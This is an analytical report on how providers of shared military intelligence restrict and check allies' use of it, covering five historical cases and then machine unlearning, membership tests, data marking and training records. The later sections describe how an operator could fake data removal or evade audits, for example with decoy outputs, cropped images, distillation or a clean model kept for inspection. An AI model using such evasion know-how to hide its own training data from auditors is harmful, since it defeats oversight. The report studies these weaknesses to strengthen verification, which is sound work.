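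Finally, shared intelligence is harder to recover than arms. When an ally returns or destroys a missile in front of a witness, it no longer has that missile. When it wipes a hard drive of shared images, it destroys one copy and can offer only a signed statement that no others exist. Even an honest statement may not be enough, because a model already trained on the images keeps what it learned.

Some kinds of shared data are more like exported arms than others. A provider can stop a live video feed, as it can stop a shipment of missiles, and the ally soon notices. It can also give each ally a slightly different version of a file, so that it can trace a leaked copy. That helps catch a recipient who passes the file to an outsider, but not one who quietly puts it to a new use.

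### What carries over

Inspection before delivery would also work well for shared intelligence. DSCA will not let sensitive weapons go to an uncertified site, and a provider could likewise refuse to send bulk data until its engineers had examined the ally's network, access controls and logging. Before the data is sent, the ally still wants it, and the provider has lost nothing if the sharing doesn't go ahead. The provider could also have the ally pay for the inspection, as weapons buyers already pay for extra controls the United States demands, such as American custody.

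A register like the one used for exported arms would also help track shared intelligence. The military sends serial numbers to the arms database before shipment, so everyone starts from the same record. In 1993, the NSA's reviewers could not produce a full list of what the agency shared with Britain. A provider that logged each bulk transfer, with its fingerprint, stated purpose and conditions, would at least know what to ask about. It could also compare the log with an ally's training records if it ever saw them.

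The rule requiring consent for a change of end use needs only clearer wording. An agreement could state that training, testing or updating a targeting model is a new use and requires written approval. The aircraft case is a good argument for being this explicit, because officials there had a suspicion they could not act on without a definition.

Blue Lantern's treatment of refusals may be the most useful practice. If a buyer will not cooperate, officials can rate the case unfavourable and deny the licence without proving that the buyer diverted anything. Under Golden Sentry, a recipient likewise gets an unfavourable report if it does not give a DSCA team the entry papers it needs. With shared data, the ally holds nearly all the evidence, so a provider could treat a refusal to show training records as a breach in itself. The provider would still have to be willing to act on the refusal, and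 judging by the $46 billion in sales, that often seems to be the harder part.

Monitoring allies' military AI would mean dropping some practices used for arms. Giving 90 days' notice does little harm when inspectors want to count missiles, because an ally that has lost one can't easily replace it, but an ally could swap a forbidden AI model for a permitted one in an afternoon. Self-reporting is also riskier for data than for missiles. If Ukraine miscounts its missiles, American staff can check a sample later, but nobody can later count the copies made of a dataset.

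Inspections might also be lightest for the allies that receive the most raw data. All exported American encryption equipment comes under enhanced monitoring, but DSCA lets NATO members, Australia and New Zealand check their own stock. These countries include every other member of the Five Eyes. If intelligence providers followed the same practice, the Five Eyes allies would be inspecting themselves.

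## Have limits on intelligence changed how partners use force?

Almost nobody inspects how allies use shared intelligence, so the best evidence on whether conditions work comes from cases where a provider restricted or stopped sharing. Five cases are well enough known to compare. The United States limited aircraft-tracking data for Peru and Colombia from 1994, and targeting intelligence for Ukraine from 2022. Britain said it passed Israel only information about hostages in Gaza, and American officials briefly cut Israel's access to drone video in 2024. In 2025 several countries withheld intelligence from the United States because it was killing suspected drug smugglers at sea.

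Limits on shared intelligence can spare the provider from complicity, since a state whose information played no part in an unlawful strike has not helped to carry it out. They can also lead the recipient to attack fewer people, check its targets more carefully or stop. A provider can avoid complicity by sending nothing. Only a change in the recipient's conduct protects the people who might be killed, but this is harder to achieve because the recipient may have other sources or may not mind losing this one.

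Declassified files and videotapes document the Peruvian case. For the later cases, most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters, or from ministers who refused to give details. No public account connects any of the five limits to an AI system.

### Tracking data for Peru and Colombia

In the early 1990s smugglers flew semi-refined cocaine from Peru to Colombia in small planes. Peruvian fighters had no radar and could find these planes only by sight, so they depended on American tracking to intercept them. The United States began sharing real-time tracking data with both countries in July 1990, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a research group that obtained the government's files. When Colombia considered using weapons to force planes down, the State Department objected that American and international law allowed this only in self-defence. Colombia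 adopted procedures for forcing planes down but did not put them into effect for more than three years.

Peru adopted a similar policy in 1993, and Colombia announced in March 1994 that it would start applying its own. That spring the Pentagon stopped sending the data because American officials who helped destroy a civilian aircraft might be committing a federal crime. The Justice Department confirmed in a formal opinion that they could be prosecuted.

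The halt protected American officials but did not persuade Peru. When the US embassy asked for a guarantee that Peru would not fire on civilian aircraft in flight, the Peruvian defence minister suggested that the United States suspend all its intelligence flights over the country until it made up its mind. The American ambassador to Colombia called the ban "totally unnecessary". When senior officials in Washington discussed what to do in June, they thought it highly unlikely that either Peru or Colombia would drop its policy. Restricting the use of tracking data that could lead to a shootdown would have required separating it from the rest, which most of them thought infeasible.

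The remaining option was to change American law, and President Clinton chose it on 21 June. He did not make resumption depend on solving the problem under international law. Congress then gave officials of both governments immunity on two conditions. First, there had to be reasonable suspicion that the aircraft was mainly engaged in drug trafficking. Second, the president had to determine that trafficking was an extraordinary threat to the partner's national security and that the partner had procedures to protect innocent life. These had to include, at a minimum, effective ways to identify and warn a plane before anyone fired at it.

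Clinton made that determination for Peru in December 1994, and a memorandum set out the procedures both governments had agreed on. Peruvian officers had to establish that a plane was suspect, try to reach it by radio, give visual signals, fire warning shots and get a senior commander's permission before shooting it down. CIA staff had to watch the interceptions and report any deviation. Data sharing resumed in March 1995.

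The conditions on US intelligence for Peru's shootdowns looked unusually strong on paper. Peru had promised specific steps, US staff were present, and a camera on the tracking plane filmed the interceptions. Yet the CIA Inspector General's *Procedures Used in Narcotics Airbridge Denial Program in Peru, 1995-2001* (2008) found violations in all 15 shootdowns that followed. The Peruvian air force never gave the required visual signals. In eight of the shootdowns before the last one, nobody had properly identified the plane as a likely trafficker. In six, less than two minutes passed between the first warning and permission to fire.

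The crews skipped steps because following the procedures could give the target time to escape, and because shooting a plane down was often easier than forcing it to land. CIA officers knew of most of the violations and condoned them. After all but one of the shootdowns, they failed to report deviations as the memorandum required. They cabled headquarters that everyone had followed the rules, and headquarters passed this on to Congress.

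The last shootdown took place on 20 April 2001. A CIA plane was tracking a small floatplane carrying an American missionary family along the Amazon. The U.S. State Department's *Peru Investigation Report* (2001) reconstructs what happened over the next hour. The floatplane had no active flight plan, so the Peruvian command post treated it as suspect, although staff at a nearby air base knew the plane and where it had spent the night. A Peruvian officer aboard the tracking plane called on three radio frequencies, but the floatplane's pilot was listening to a different radio. A fighter fired warning shots that nobody in the floatplane noticed.

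The American pilot of the tracking plane said more than once, in English, that the target did not fit the profile of a smuggler, and he suggested following it until it landed. The Peruvian officer did not understand him. The fighter's co-pilot read out the floatplane's registration number over the radio, but the command post never heard it. A Peruvian general authorised deadly force by telephone from Lima. The fighter then opened fire, killing Veronica Bowers and her infant daughter Charity and wounding the floatplane's pilot. The American crew had no place in the chain of command, and their call to stop firing came too late.

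Washington suspended the programme. CIA officers told Congress that the shootdown was an aberration. Within a month an internal task force had reviewed the tapes and found none that showed crews following all the procedures, but on the advice of the agency's lawyers it did not formally report this. Relying on the CIA's account, the government paid the victims $8 million, and in 2005 the Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone. The State Department's investigators, who had no authority to assign blame, concluded that the written procedures had become less detailed in the late 1990s. The inspector general later showed that crews had broken the procedures from the start. The United States had the access that a provider would want for an audit, but the officers who checked compliance also ran the programme.

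The United States never resumed the programme in Peru, but it did in Colombia in August 2003, under an agreement that addressed many of the earlier failures. GAO's *Air Bridge Denial Program in Colombia Has Implemented New Safeguards* (2005) describes three American safety monitors for every mission: one at the Colombian command centre in Bogotá, one at a US task force in Florida and one on the surveillance plane. All speak fluent Spanish and have a radio channel to themselves. They follow a checklist with fixed wording for each step, and must suspend the mission if they lose contact with each other.

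If any monitor objects, he pulls all American resources out of the mission, including the surveillance plane. The mission can resume only if the crews resolve the problem. Managers from both countries review the video afterwards, and the United States recertifies the programme every year. By June 2005 the monitors had objected in ten missions, twice because crews had misapplied the checklist. The auditors watched recordings of earlier missions and the start of a live one, and reported that crews were following the steps.

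This is the clearest evidence in the five cases that a condition changed how a partner used force, but it is limited. Between October 2003 and July 2005 the Colombian air force found only 48 of about 390 suspicious aircraft it pursued, so its pilots had few chances to make a fatal mistake. Both governments accepted the stricter rules for a long time. The US president renewed support for the programme in July 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Aircraft Interdiction*.

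The same programme had both effects at different times. The 1994 halt kept American officials from being complicit but secured no promise from Peru. The law that ended the halt gave those officials immunity while Peruvian pilots kept skipping the safeguards. Colombian crews changed how they worked only after the United States gave independent monitors the power to stop a mission in progress.

### Coordinates for Ukraine

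In April 2022, during a routine exchange, American naval officers told their Ukrainian counterparts that the Russian flagship Moskva had appeared on the radar. Ukraine sank the ship without warning the Americans. The Biden administration had not intended to help attack such a prominent symbol of Russian power, according to a *New York Times* investigation translated by the Bulgarian news agency BGNES. The reporter conducted more than 300 interviews with officials in several countries and named some of the officials.

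The rules soon became much more specific. At a US Army base in Wiesbaden, Germany, American and allied officers searched satellite images and intercepts for Russian forces and sent the coordinates to Ukraine, but they sent none for targets inside Russia. The White House also banned sharing the whereabouts of Russia's most senior leaders, such as Valery Gerasimov, chief of the general staff. Ukrainian officers saw lists of coordinates in order of priority, with nothing to show how the Americans had found them.

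Washington adopted these limits mainly to reduce the risk that Russia would retaliate against NATO, and concerns about civilian deaths or legal complicity played little part. As with Peru, though, the United States was protecting itself, here from being drawn into a war.

The limits changed how Ukraine used force when it needed American help. The strictest applied to HIMARS, a launcher for satellite-guided rockets with a range of about 50 miles. Ukrainian crews were to fire only at coordinates the Americans supplied, and they needed an electronic card to launch a rocket, which the Americans could deactivate at any time. In the first year of the war, the Wiesbaden headquarters vetted and oversaw virtually every HIMARS strike, according to The New York Times' *Key takeaways from United States’ secret military partnership with Ukraine*.

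Withholding information alone did much less. In late April 2022, Gerasimov planned a secret visit to the front. The Americans found out and did not tell Ukraine, fearing an attack on him, but the Ukrainians learned of the visit anyway. Senior American officials asked them not to strike, but the message arrived after the attack had begun. Dozens of Russians died, though Gerasimov survived, according to Euromaidan Press' *US warned Ukraine against killing Russian top general Gerasimov*, which draws on earlier reporting in The New York Times.

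Ukraine also remained free to hit targets inside Russia with its own intelligence and weapons. As it gained more independence within the partnership, it told the Americans less about its plans.

The United States then loosened the limits because of the state of the war and its own growing tolerance for risk, not as a reward to Ukraine for keeping to the earlier rules. In the spring of 2024, to protect Kharkiv, the Biden administration let officers in Wiesbaden supply coordinates within a defined zone of Russian territory. It widened the zone after North Korea sent troops to help Russia. The CIA could request exceptions to its own ban, and in September 2024 a swarm of drones destroyed a munitions depot at Toropets, 290 miles north of the Ukrainian border.

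After President Trump and President Zelensky argued on television in the Oval Office, the United States froze military aid and, on 5 March 2025, restricted intelligence sharing. Some HIMARS batteries stopped receiving coordinates for targets 40 miles away or more, according to Forbes' *Abruptly Blocking Intel, The U.S. Hamstrings Ukraine’s HIMARS*. Carleton University's *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine* judged that the pause in sharing significantly reduced Ukraine's ability to make precision strikes.

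On 11 March, at talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine said it was ready to accept an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire if Russia did the same. The two governments announced that the United States would immediately lift its pause on intelligence sharing. The director of national intelligence confirmed the next day that the pause had ended, according to The Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms*.

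This suspension had the quickest visible result of those considered here, but weapons deliveries had stopped too, so it is hard to know how much the loss of intelligence contributed. The Americans wanted Ukraine to accept a ceasefire proposal, and were not objecting to how it had used their information. They needed no inspection to see whether Ukraine had accepted, whereas it is much harder to check whether a partner takes enough care before a strike.

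Eight months later, Washington reportedly repeated the threat. Kyiv Post's *Brick by Brick, Dull As Drones, Ugly Americans in Kyiv* cited a Reuters report that the Americans would cut off military intelligence if Ukraine did not sign a peace plan within a week.

### British flights over Gaza

On 2 December 2023 Britain announced that its military aircraft would look for hostages in Gaza. The Ministry of Defence promised in *UK military activity in the Eastern Mediterranean* (2023) to pass on "only information relating to hostage rescue", and only to the authorities responsible for it. The general security agreements let a provider set narrow purposes like this one. This is the only one of the five limits that the provider published in advance.

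The aircraft, Royal Air Force Shadows based in Cyprus, flew almost every day, and Harding's *UK air force halts spy plane flights over Gaza* (2025) notes that Israel permitted the flights. Declassified UK's *Britain sent over 500 spy flights to Gaza* (2025) counted at least 518 by March 2025. By August, flight trackers estimated more than 600, and the ministry had reportedly moved some of the work to an American contractor, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK spy flights from Akrotiri over Gaza spark questions about intelligence sharing* (2025).

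Britain's Ministry of Defence checked its own compliance. In June 2025 a defence minister told Parliament that Britain passed on information only when "satisfied it will be used in accordance with international humanitarian law", according to Parallel Parliament's *Israel* (2025). UK Defence Journal's *Britain insists Gaza flights solely for hostage rescue* reported that Defence Secretary John Healey had written to the chair of the Defence Committee that the ministry had "robust policies, practices and processes". In these statements, neither minister explained how officials judged what Israel would do with the information, or whether anyone later asked what it had done.

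Nobody outside government could confirm that Britain sent only hostage information, or that Israel used it only for rescues, as promised. In November 2025 a minister declined to tell Parliament whether the flights had led to any hostage's release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Gaza* (2025). The most specific evidence so far came that month from a freedom of information request. Byline Times' *UK Government Flouted Own Rules Designed to Stop Gaza Intelligence Harming Palestinian Civilians* (2025) reported that the Foreign Office held no human rights risk assessments, ministerial submissions or guidance on sharing intelligence with Israel since 2023. Under a 2011 framework, officials are supposed to assess the human rights risks before giving another state security assistance, and to consult ministers if the risks are serious.

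The headline overstates the evidence. The Ministry of Defence ran the flights and may have unreleased assessments of its own. But Parliament's intelligence committee has said that British intelligence sharing must take account of the Foreign Office's risk assessments, and the Foreign Office apparently had none. Milanovic told Byline Times that missing paperwork was "always troubling" and that there was always a risk that Britain had been wilfully blind to what Israel was doing. In his reading of the law, a state can be responsible if it deliberately avoids the facts.

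Israel could also have complied with the use restriction and still used British information in ways that led to civilian deaths. An earlier article in Byline Times (2025) suggested that the flights could help Israeli commanders rule out the presence of hostages in a given area. A report that a building holds no hostages relates to hostage rescue, but it also removes one reason not to bomb the building. Rescues could also be deadly. On 8 June 2024, an Israeli operation to free hostages in the Nuseirat refugee camp killed more than 270 Palestinians, according to the same article. The Royal Air Force had flown 24 missions in the two weeks before the operation. No public evidence shows that those flights contributed to it, but if they did, the use restriction would have permitted it.

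The last flight took place on 10 October 2025, after Israel and Hamas agreed to a peace plan for Gaza. Britain stopped the flights because their stated purpose had ended, and it accused nobody of misusing the information. On 19 October 2026 the government rejected a call for an independent inquiry into British involvement in Israel's operations, saying that existing parliamentary scrutiny was enough, as UK Parliament's *Gaza* (2026) records. Ministers had cited the security of future hostage rescues as a reason not to give Parliament the details.

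At most, then, the case shows a provider trying to avoid complicity, and the public has only the government's word that it succeeded. The limit was unlikely to change Israeli conduct, since it left Israel free to fight the rest of the war with its other intelligence. Britain had an unusual chance to check on its partner, because British aircraft were filming the territory where the strikes took place. AOAV, a British charity that studies armed violence, points out in *Britain’s Gaza spy flights may hold evidence of attacks on Palestinian civilians* that the government has not disclosed whether it kept or examined any such footage.

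### The American drone feed for Israel

The American limits of 2024 were more ambitious, because the United States was helping Israel hunt Hamas fighters as well as find hostages. After the attack of 7 October 2023, a team led by the Pentagon and the CIA flew Reaper drones over Gaza and gave Israel the live video. Banco and Landay reported that US officials cut off this feed for a time in 2024 and restored it after new assurances. The officials also restricted how Israel could use some intelligence against senior targets.

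Israel is known to have responded with a promise, but none of the six anonymous sources described a change in how Shin Bet treated prisoners, how Israeli officers chose targets, or how many civilian deaths they would accept. There may have been changes that the sources did not know about or did not mention. Asked about the suspension, the Israeli military said only that strategic intelligence cooperation had continued throughout the war.

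The restriction on senior targets could have had a more direct effect. If Israel had needed American intelligence to find a commander, and the terms had ruled out striking him in a crowded building, people in that building might have lived. But only two sources mentioned the restriction. Israel might also have found him by other means, as Ukraine found out about Gerasimov's visit. Reuters could not establish what the drone video gave Israel that it could not get on its own.

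The two officials who explained the aim called it limited and tactical, saying their colleagues wanted to make sure that Israel used American information in line with the law of war. A new assurance served that aim formally. It mainly protected the provider, because it gave the agencies a basis for saying that they expected lawful use, as the rule on assurances requires.

American analysts had been comparing Israel's actions with the US definition of a war crime. Their assessments were not legal opinions, but two people familiar with them said they raised serious questions about Israeli attacks that killed civilians and about the treatment of prisoners. Late in the year the United States also learned that Israel's own military lawyers had warned of evidence that could support war crimes charges.

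In the last weeks of his presidency, Biden chaired a meeting where intelligence officials proposed a more formal cut to some of the intelligence that Israel had received since October 2023. The sharing arrangement was about to expire. Biden decided against the cut. According to two people familiar with the meeting, he said that the incoming Trump administration would probably renew the sharing and that his lawyers had found no violation of international law.

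His reasons closely match the two effects. If the lawyers were right, the United States was not complicit and did not need to protect itself. If a new president would restore the supply within weeks, a cut was unlikely to change how Israel fought. The officials who proposed the cut could have answered that the lawyers were wrong, since the new evidence pointed the other way, and that a formal refusal would at least have put the concern on record. It would also have required the next administration to decide deliberately to resume the supply.

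### Withholding intelligence from the United States

In 2025 the United States began destroying boats that it suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the Pacific. By mid-November it had carried out 20 strikes and killed 83 people, Just Security reported. Three decades earlier, American lawyers had warned Colombia that it could not lawfully shoot at suspected drug planes. Now Colombia objected to the American killings, and partners of the United States had begun to limit the intelligence they sent it.

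For years, Britain had shared intelligence to help the US Coast Guard stop drug shipments. Officials feared the United States would use the information to attack boats, so Britain suspended the sharing more than a month before this became public. Colombia suspended sharing with American intelligence agencies until the strikes ended. The Netherlands reportedly became more cautious, worried that its intelligence might support human rights violations or help Russia. Canada kept working with the Coast Guard but told the United States not to use its information for the strikes.

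These accounts vary in quality. President Gustavo Petro publicly defended Colombia's decision. CNN first reported the British suspension, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false without explaining what was wrong with it. The Dutch limits are known mainly from press reports.

Canada's condition was the hardest to check, since it relied on the Americans to keep information given to the Coast Guard away from the forces that attacked the boats, and a provider cannot see from outside whether they do. American officials had judged in 1994 that this kind of separation was infeasible with tracking data, and a boat's location is much the same kind of information. Britain and Colombia avoided this problem by sending nothing.

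Suspension worked well as a way to stay out of the strikes. A government that had stopped sending information about boats could not have contributed to the next strike, so it avoided the legal risk that Just Security's commentary described. It is uncertain whether governments suspended sharing for this reason, because ministers might have acted on policy grounds without formal legal advice, according to the commentary.

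After Britain stopped sharing intelligence, the United States kept attacking boats and said openly that it would attack more. Colombia had made an explicit demand when it suspended sharing, and by mid-November the United States had not met it. The commentary also cites earlier refusals, such as France's decision to curtail intelligence cooperation over the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which did not end that war.

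It isn't clear that any of the strikes depended on a partner's intelligence, and the United States had plenty of its own ways to find boats. In Colombia after 2003, an American monitor could stop a mission by withdrawing the surveillance plane it relied on. The allies who withheld intelligence in 2025 had no such immediate way to stop a strike.

Mexico opposed the U.S. strikes and then announced an arrangement under which its own navy would intercept suspected boats near the two countries' coasts, so that the United States would have no reason to attack them there. If the navy reaches a boat first, the people aboard face arrest and may survive. The arrangement places no condition on intelligence, but it is the only one of these responses that offered Washington another way to stop the boats.

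## Can a restriction on data survive the training of a model?

Britain and Colombia could keep their intelligence out of the next American boat strike by no longer sending boat locations, because each location was a separate piece of information. A provider can't do the same with images that have already trained an ally's model. The ally can destroy every file it received and still use the model trained on them. Most restrictions on shared data apply to files, so they lose much of their effect once training ends. A provider can also write terms that apply to the model itself, but it then has to find out what the ally trained and on what data. Tests for whether a model was trained on particular data are less reliable than their headline accuracy suggests.

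### What stays in the weights

A database of intercepted calls stores each call as a separate record. If a provider asks its ally to remove one call, an engineer searches for it, deletes it and any backup copies, and searches again to confirm that it is gone, leaving the other records unchanged.

A model that recognises vehicles in drone images has no list of images to search. During training, software shows the model a small batch of labelled images, measures how wrong its answers are, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error:

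$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla \ell(w_t; x_i)$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $B$ is the number of images in the batch, and $\ell$ is the model's error on image $x_i$. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ gives the direction to move each weight to change that error, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size.

An image affects the model only through the average correction for its batch. The next batch starts from the altered weights, so every later correction depends on all the earlier ones. To remove one image's effect exactly, an engineer would have to recompute every later step without it, which amounts to training the model again.

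The model is also far smaller than its data. Five million images of 200 kilobytes each fill a terabyte, while a mid-sized recognition model with 25 million weights takes up about 100 megabytes, or 20 bytes per image. Most of the images therefore cannot be recovered from the model. Models do sometimes memorise individual examples, and in February 2026 French authorities invited organisations to try PANAME, a tool that tests whether personal data can be extracted from a model, according to Gibson Dunn's *Europe* (2026). But the model can recognise a vehicle without having memorised any picture of one.

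An engineer can copy a model's weights in seconds and train the copy on new images for a different job. Engineers can also train a "student" model to reproduce the first model's answers, a technique called distillation. The student may never process any of the provider's images, so a promise not to train on those images would not literally cover the student's training.

### A provider withdraws 250,000 images

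Suppose an ally trains a recognition model on 5 million drone images, 250,000 of them (5 percent) from a provider that withdraws its consent a year later. Training goes through the whole set 20 times in batches of 500, which makes 200,000 updates. An average batch contains 25 of the provider's images, so nearly every update mixes the two countries' data.

The ally could retrain the model from scratch on the remaining 4.75 million images. This would remove the provider's influence, because the new model would never see the provider's images, and the computing is cheap for a model of this size. At 2,000 images a second, a plausible speed for one modern AI chip, 20 passes through the images take about 13 hours. The ally would spend far more on testing the new model and installing it on every drone and in every headquarters.

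The new model might also be less accurate. Losing 5 percent of the images may hardly affect overall accuracy, but if the provider's images were the only ones showing a rare missile launcher, the new model would miss it. CIGI's *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a study of data in military AI, notes that military training data is scarce and scattered among owners who may not want to give it up, so the ally may have no substitute.

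Retraining a very large general model from scratch would be much harder to justify, because it can take thousands of chips and months of work. If the provider's data was used only in a final round of fine-tuning, the ally could return to the version it saved before that round and repeat the round without the data.

The ally could also have prepared for a withdrawal. A method called SISA splits the training set into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. If all the provider's images are in one part, the ally can discard that part's model and keep the others. The ally has to choose this design before training, and the combined system is often less accurate because each model learns from less data.

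Instead of retraining, the ally could try machine unlearning, which adjusts the existing model until it resembles one that never saw the withdrawn images. One technique, SCRUB, trains the model to match its original outputs on the retained images and diverge from them on the withdrawn ones. Another, SSD, shrinks the weights that are disproportionately important for the withdrawn images. Both are usually much faster than retraining, but they need the withdrawn images, so a provider that insists on immediate deletion of its files may prevent the ally from unlearning them.

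The easiest choice is to delete the files and leave the model unchanged. The ally could then truthfully certify that it no longer held any of the provider's images, but the model would recognise vehicles exactly as before.

### Can the provider confirm the removal?

A check that the model has been properly retrained has to establish whether it responds to the withdrawn images as it does to pictures it has never seen. Testing whether it still recognises them does not work, because a properly retrained model would recognise most of them too, having learned from many similar vehicles among the other 4.75 million images.

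*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of the field, divides such checks into behavioural ones, which examine a model's answers, and parametric ones, which examine its internal parameters. Behavioural checks require much less from the ally, since the provider only has to send images and read the replies, but they are easy to fool.

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed how easily an operator can fake the removal of data from a model. They tested image classifiers trained on three public datasets of everyday objects and faces. In one trick, the operator leaves the model unchanged but keeps a list of the withdrawn images. When an auditor submits one, the system returns answers taken from pictures the model had never seen. This passed three common behavioural checks in 97.7 percent of audits on average. A second trick, for requests to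 forget a whole category, retrained only the model's last layer and passed in 97.0 percent.

Even when the researchers did retrain without a random tenth of the images, the same checks wrongly rejected the result in roughly 5 to 10 percent of audits. An ally that had kept its promise could therefore appear to have broken it.

In Zhou and colleagues' own method, the auditor runs the old and new versions of the model side by side in an environment that exposes their intermediate calculations. The auditor compares how much those calculations changed for the withdrawn images with how much they changed for a matched set of images that stayed in the training data. Four measures track the change, including which of the model's internal units respond to an image and which other images the model represents most similarly. The auditor accepts the removal if at least two measures changed more than chance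 would explain.

The audit method judged genuine removals correctly in 98.9 percent of audits for whole categories and 94.9 percent for individual images, and it rejected more than 99 percent of fake removals. An auditor needs access to both versions of the model, the withdrawn images and a sample of the retained ones, but not the weights or the training logs. Few armed forces would give a foreign government that much.

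When the researchers carried out only three quarters of a removal request, the method still accepted the result in 65 percent of audits for individual images. If that rate carried over to the example, an ally that removed 187,500 of the 250,000 images would pass about two times in three. The method also assumes that the environment reports honestly, and it does not establish that the model tested is the one in use, so an ally could submit a clean version for inspection and keep the old one in service.

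### Was the data used at all?

Withdrawal is the easier case, because both sides agree that the ally used the images. If the ally denies using them, the provider needs evidence that the model was trained on them.

A membership test is the usual way to try to tell whether a model was trained on a particular example. Models tend to be slightly more confident about examples they were trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the original method trains several stand-in models, some with the example and some without, to learn how their answers differ. The difference in confidence shrinks as models get larger and train on larger datasets with fewer passes.

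*CheckMIABench* (2026) measured how well tests can identify the passages a language model was trained on. It used the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training. For each model, it took a copy saved just before the end of the first full pass through the training text, and compared passages the model had already seen with passages that came later. Both groups came from the same source, so they differed only in whether the model had seen them. Across models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, no test did significantly better than guessing on the main measure. One test found training passages at about 2.5 times the rate of chance on the smallest model, but its advantage shrank on larger ones.

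Image models often go through their data many times, as the ally's does in the example, so tests should work better on them. Even so, the *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) found no test that met its four conditions for a realistic threat. A test had to work on a model that was not overfitted, work on a model that performed about as well as current ones, be precise when few of the candidates were in the training set, and be practical to run. The two best-known recent tests gave reliable answers on most datasets but generally failed the other conditions.

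A provider has an advantage over a person worried about one photograph because it can test thousands of images at once. Suppose a test flags 1 percent of images that a model was not trained on and 2.5 percent of images that it was. A flag on one image is weak evidence. Across 10,000 images, however, the provider should get about 100 flags if the ally left them out of training and about 250 if the ally used them. If the ally left them out, chance would rarely move the count by more than 30.

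The calculation holds only if the 1 percent is right for the provider's own images, and images from different sources differ in ways people can't see. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that these differences are widespread and can bias the datasets researchers use to judge membership tests. A test may appear to detect training when it has only detected a different camera. The provider could avoid this by randomly holding back some images from each batch it sends, for a fair comparison later. It would still need to query the ally's model and read its confidence scores.

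Membership tests also can't show whether the provider's images influenced a particular strike. To find out whether those images led the model to pick out the van beside the bombed apartment building, an auditor would need to trace that output back to its training examples. Retraining the model without the images would give an exact answer, but engineers usually estimate their influence from gradients, by calculating whether a training step on a given image would raise or lower the model's confidence about the van.

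Estimating how much a training image influenced a model's output requires the model's weights and the training images, so only the ally or someone it gives access can do it, and nobody can if the ally has deleted those files. Researchers have found these estimates fragile in deep networks, where changes in a model's size or training settings can alter the result. No error rate appears to have been published for a military system. Searching for the training images that look most like a given target takes less computation, but a resemblance doesn't prove that an image affected the output.

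### Marks hidden in the data

A provider can make its data easier to detect by marking it before sending it. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for video in *VICTOR*. They added faint noise to about 1 percent of the clips in a dataset, left the labels correct, and kept the original versions of those clips private. A model that never trained on the marked clips tends to respond differently to a marked clip and its original. A model that did train on them has learned to handle the noise, so its two responses are more similar. To check a suspect model, an auditor sends it both versions and runs a statistical test on the differences between its responses.

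The method reached up to 100 percent accuracy on some combinations of dataset and model, and its accuracy dropped only slightly when the researchers altered the videos or the model to defeat it. The auditor needs to query the model and see its scores, but does not need to know how it was built. That is easy with a company's online service, but a foreign provider cannot query a targeting system on a closed military network unless the ally agrees.

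The provider's small share of the data is a bigger problem. If it marked 1 percent of its 250,000 images, only 2,500 of the ally's 5 million would carry marks, or 0.05 percent. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) points out that an earlier marking method assumed the owner could mark between 1 and 10 percent of the whole training set. Its researchers tested that method with a smaller share and concluded that detecting data use under such limits was still a major challenge. To mark 1 percent of the ally's images, the provider would have to mark 50,000, a fifth of everything it sent.

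Marking can also strain the relationship, since the provider is altering intelligence that the ally's analysts may rely on. Telling the ally about the marks would be more honest and might deter misuse, but the ally could then look for them.

### Records made during training

All these tests are ways to infer after training what the ally could have recorded during it. A simple record lists the settings of each training run and the digital fingerprints of every training file and the finished model. A stronger form, called proof of training, uses cryptography to show that a particular model came from running a stated procedure on a stated dataset. An auditor could then check the list for fingerprints of the provider's files.

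Such a proof can be sound and still mislead. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes an attack in which the model's owner knows in advance which data the auditor will use. The owner constructs a training set that makes the model behave well on that data, then honestly trains a decision tree on the constructed set. The proof of training passes because the training happened as stated. A certain family of statistical tests also cannot distinguish that set from the auditor's reference data.

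The ally in the example could use a simpler trick. It could crop each of the provider's images, which changes their fingerprints, or train a student model and produce accurate records for the student alone. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare the images by content and ask where their labels came from.

Records are still more useful to a provider than the tests, because they don't depend on faint traces in the model's answers. But an ally must keep them from the start, because it can't produce them years later if it kept none.

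### When regulators ordered models deleted

Civilian regulators have already had to decide what happens to a model trained on data its developer had no right to use. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, first ordered deletion in its 2019 case over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the order covered any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the data. A 2021 settlement used the same words and gave Everalbum, a photo app developer that had misled users about facial recognition, 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with their photos.

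That wording would help an intelligence provider, because nobody would have to show that 250,000 images out of 5 million made a difference to the model. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a legal study of these orders, notes that the orders have since expanded beyond models made from unlawfully collected data.

The closest parallel to an ally's targeting model is a South Korean case in which the privacy regulator ordered a foreign company, Alipay, to destroy a model that scored people. PIPC (2025) reports that Kakao Pay, a payment service, sent its users' data abroad three times in 2018 so that Alipay's Singapore company could build the model, which predicted whether a customer would have enough money for a purchase. From 2019 to 2024, Kakao Pay sent data on about 40 million people every day to feed the model. The users had not consented. The regulator also fined Kakao Pay.

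European authorities had concentrated on the underlying data, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. But Fox Rothschild's *What Happens If an AI Model Is Developed With Unlawfully Processed Personal* (2024) reports that, according to the EU's data protection board, regulators may order the erasure of a whole dataset or of the model itself, if that is proportionate. One consideration is whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

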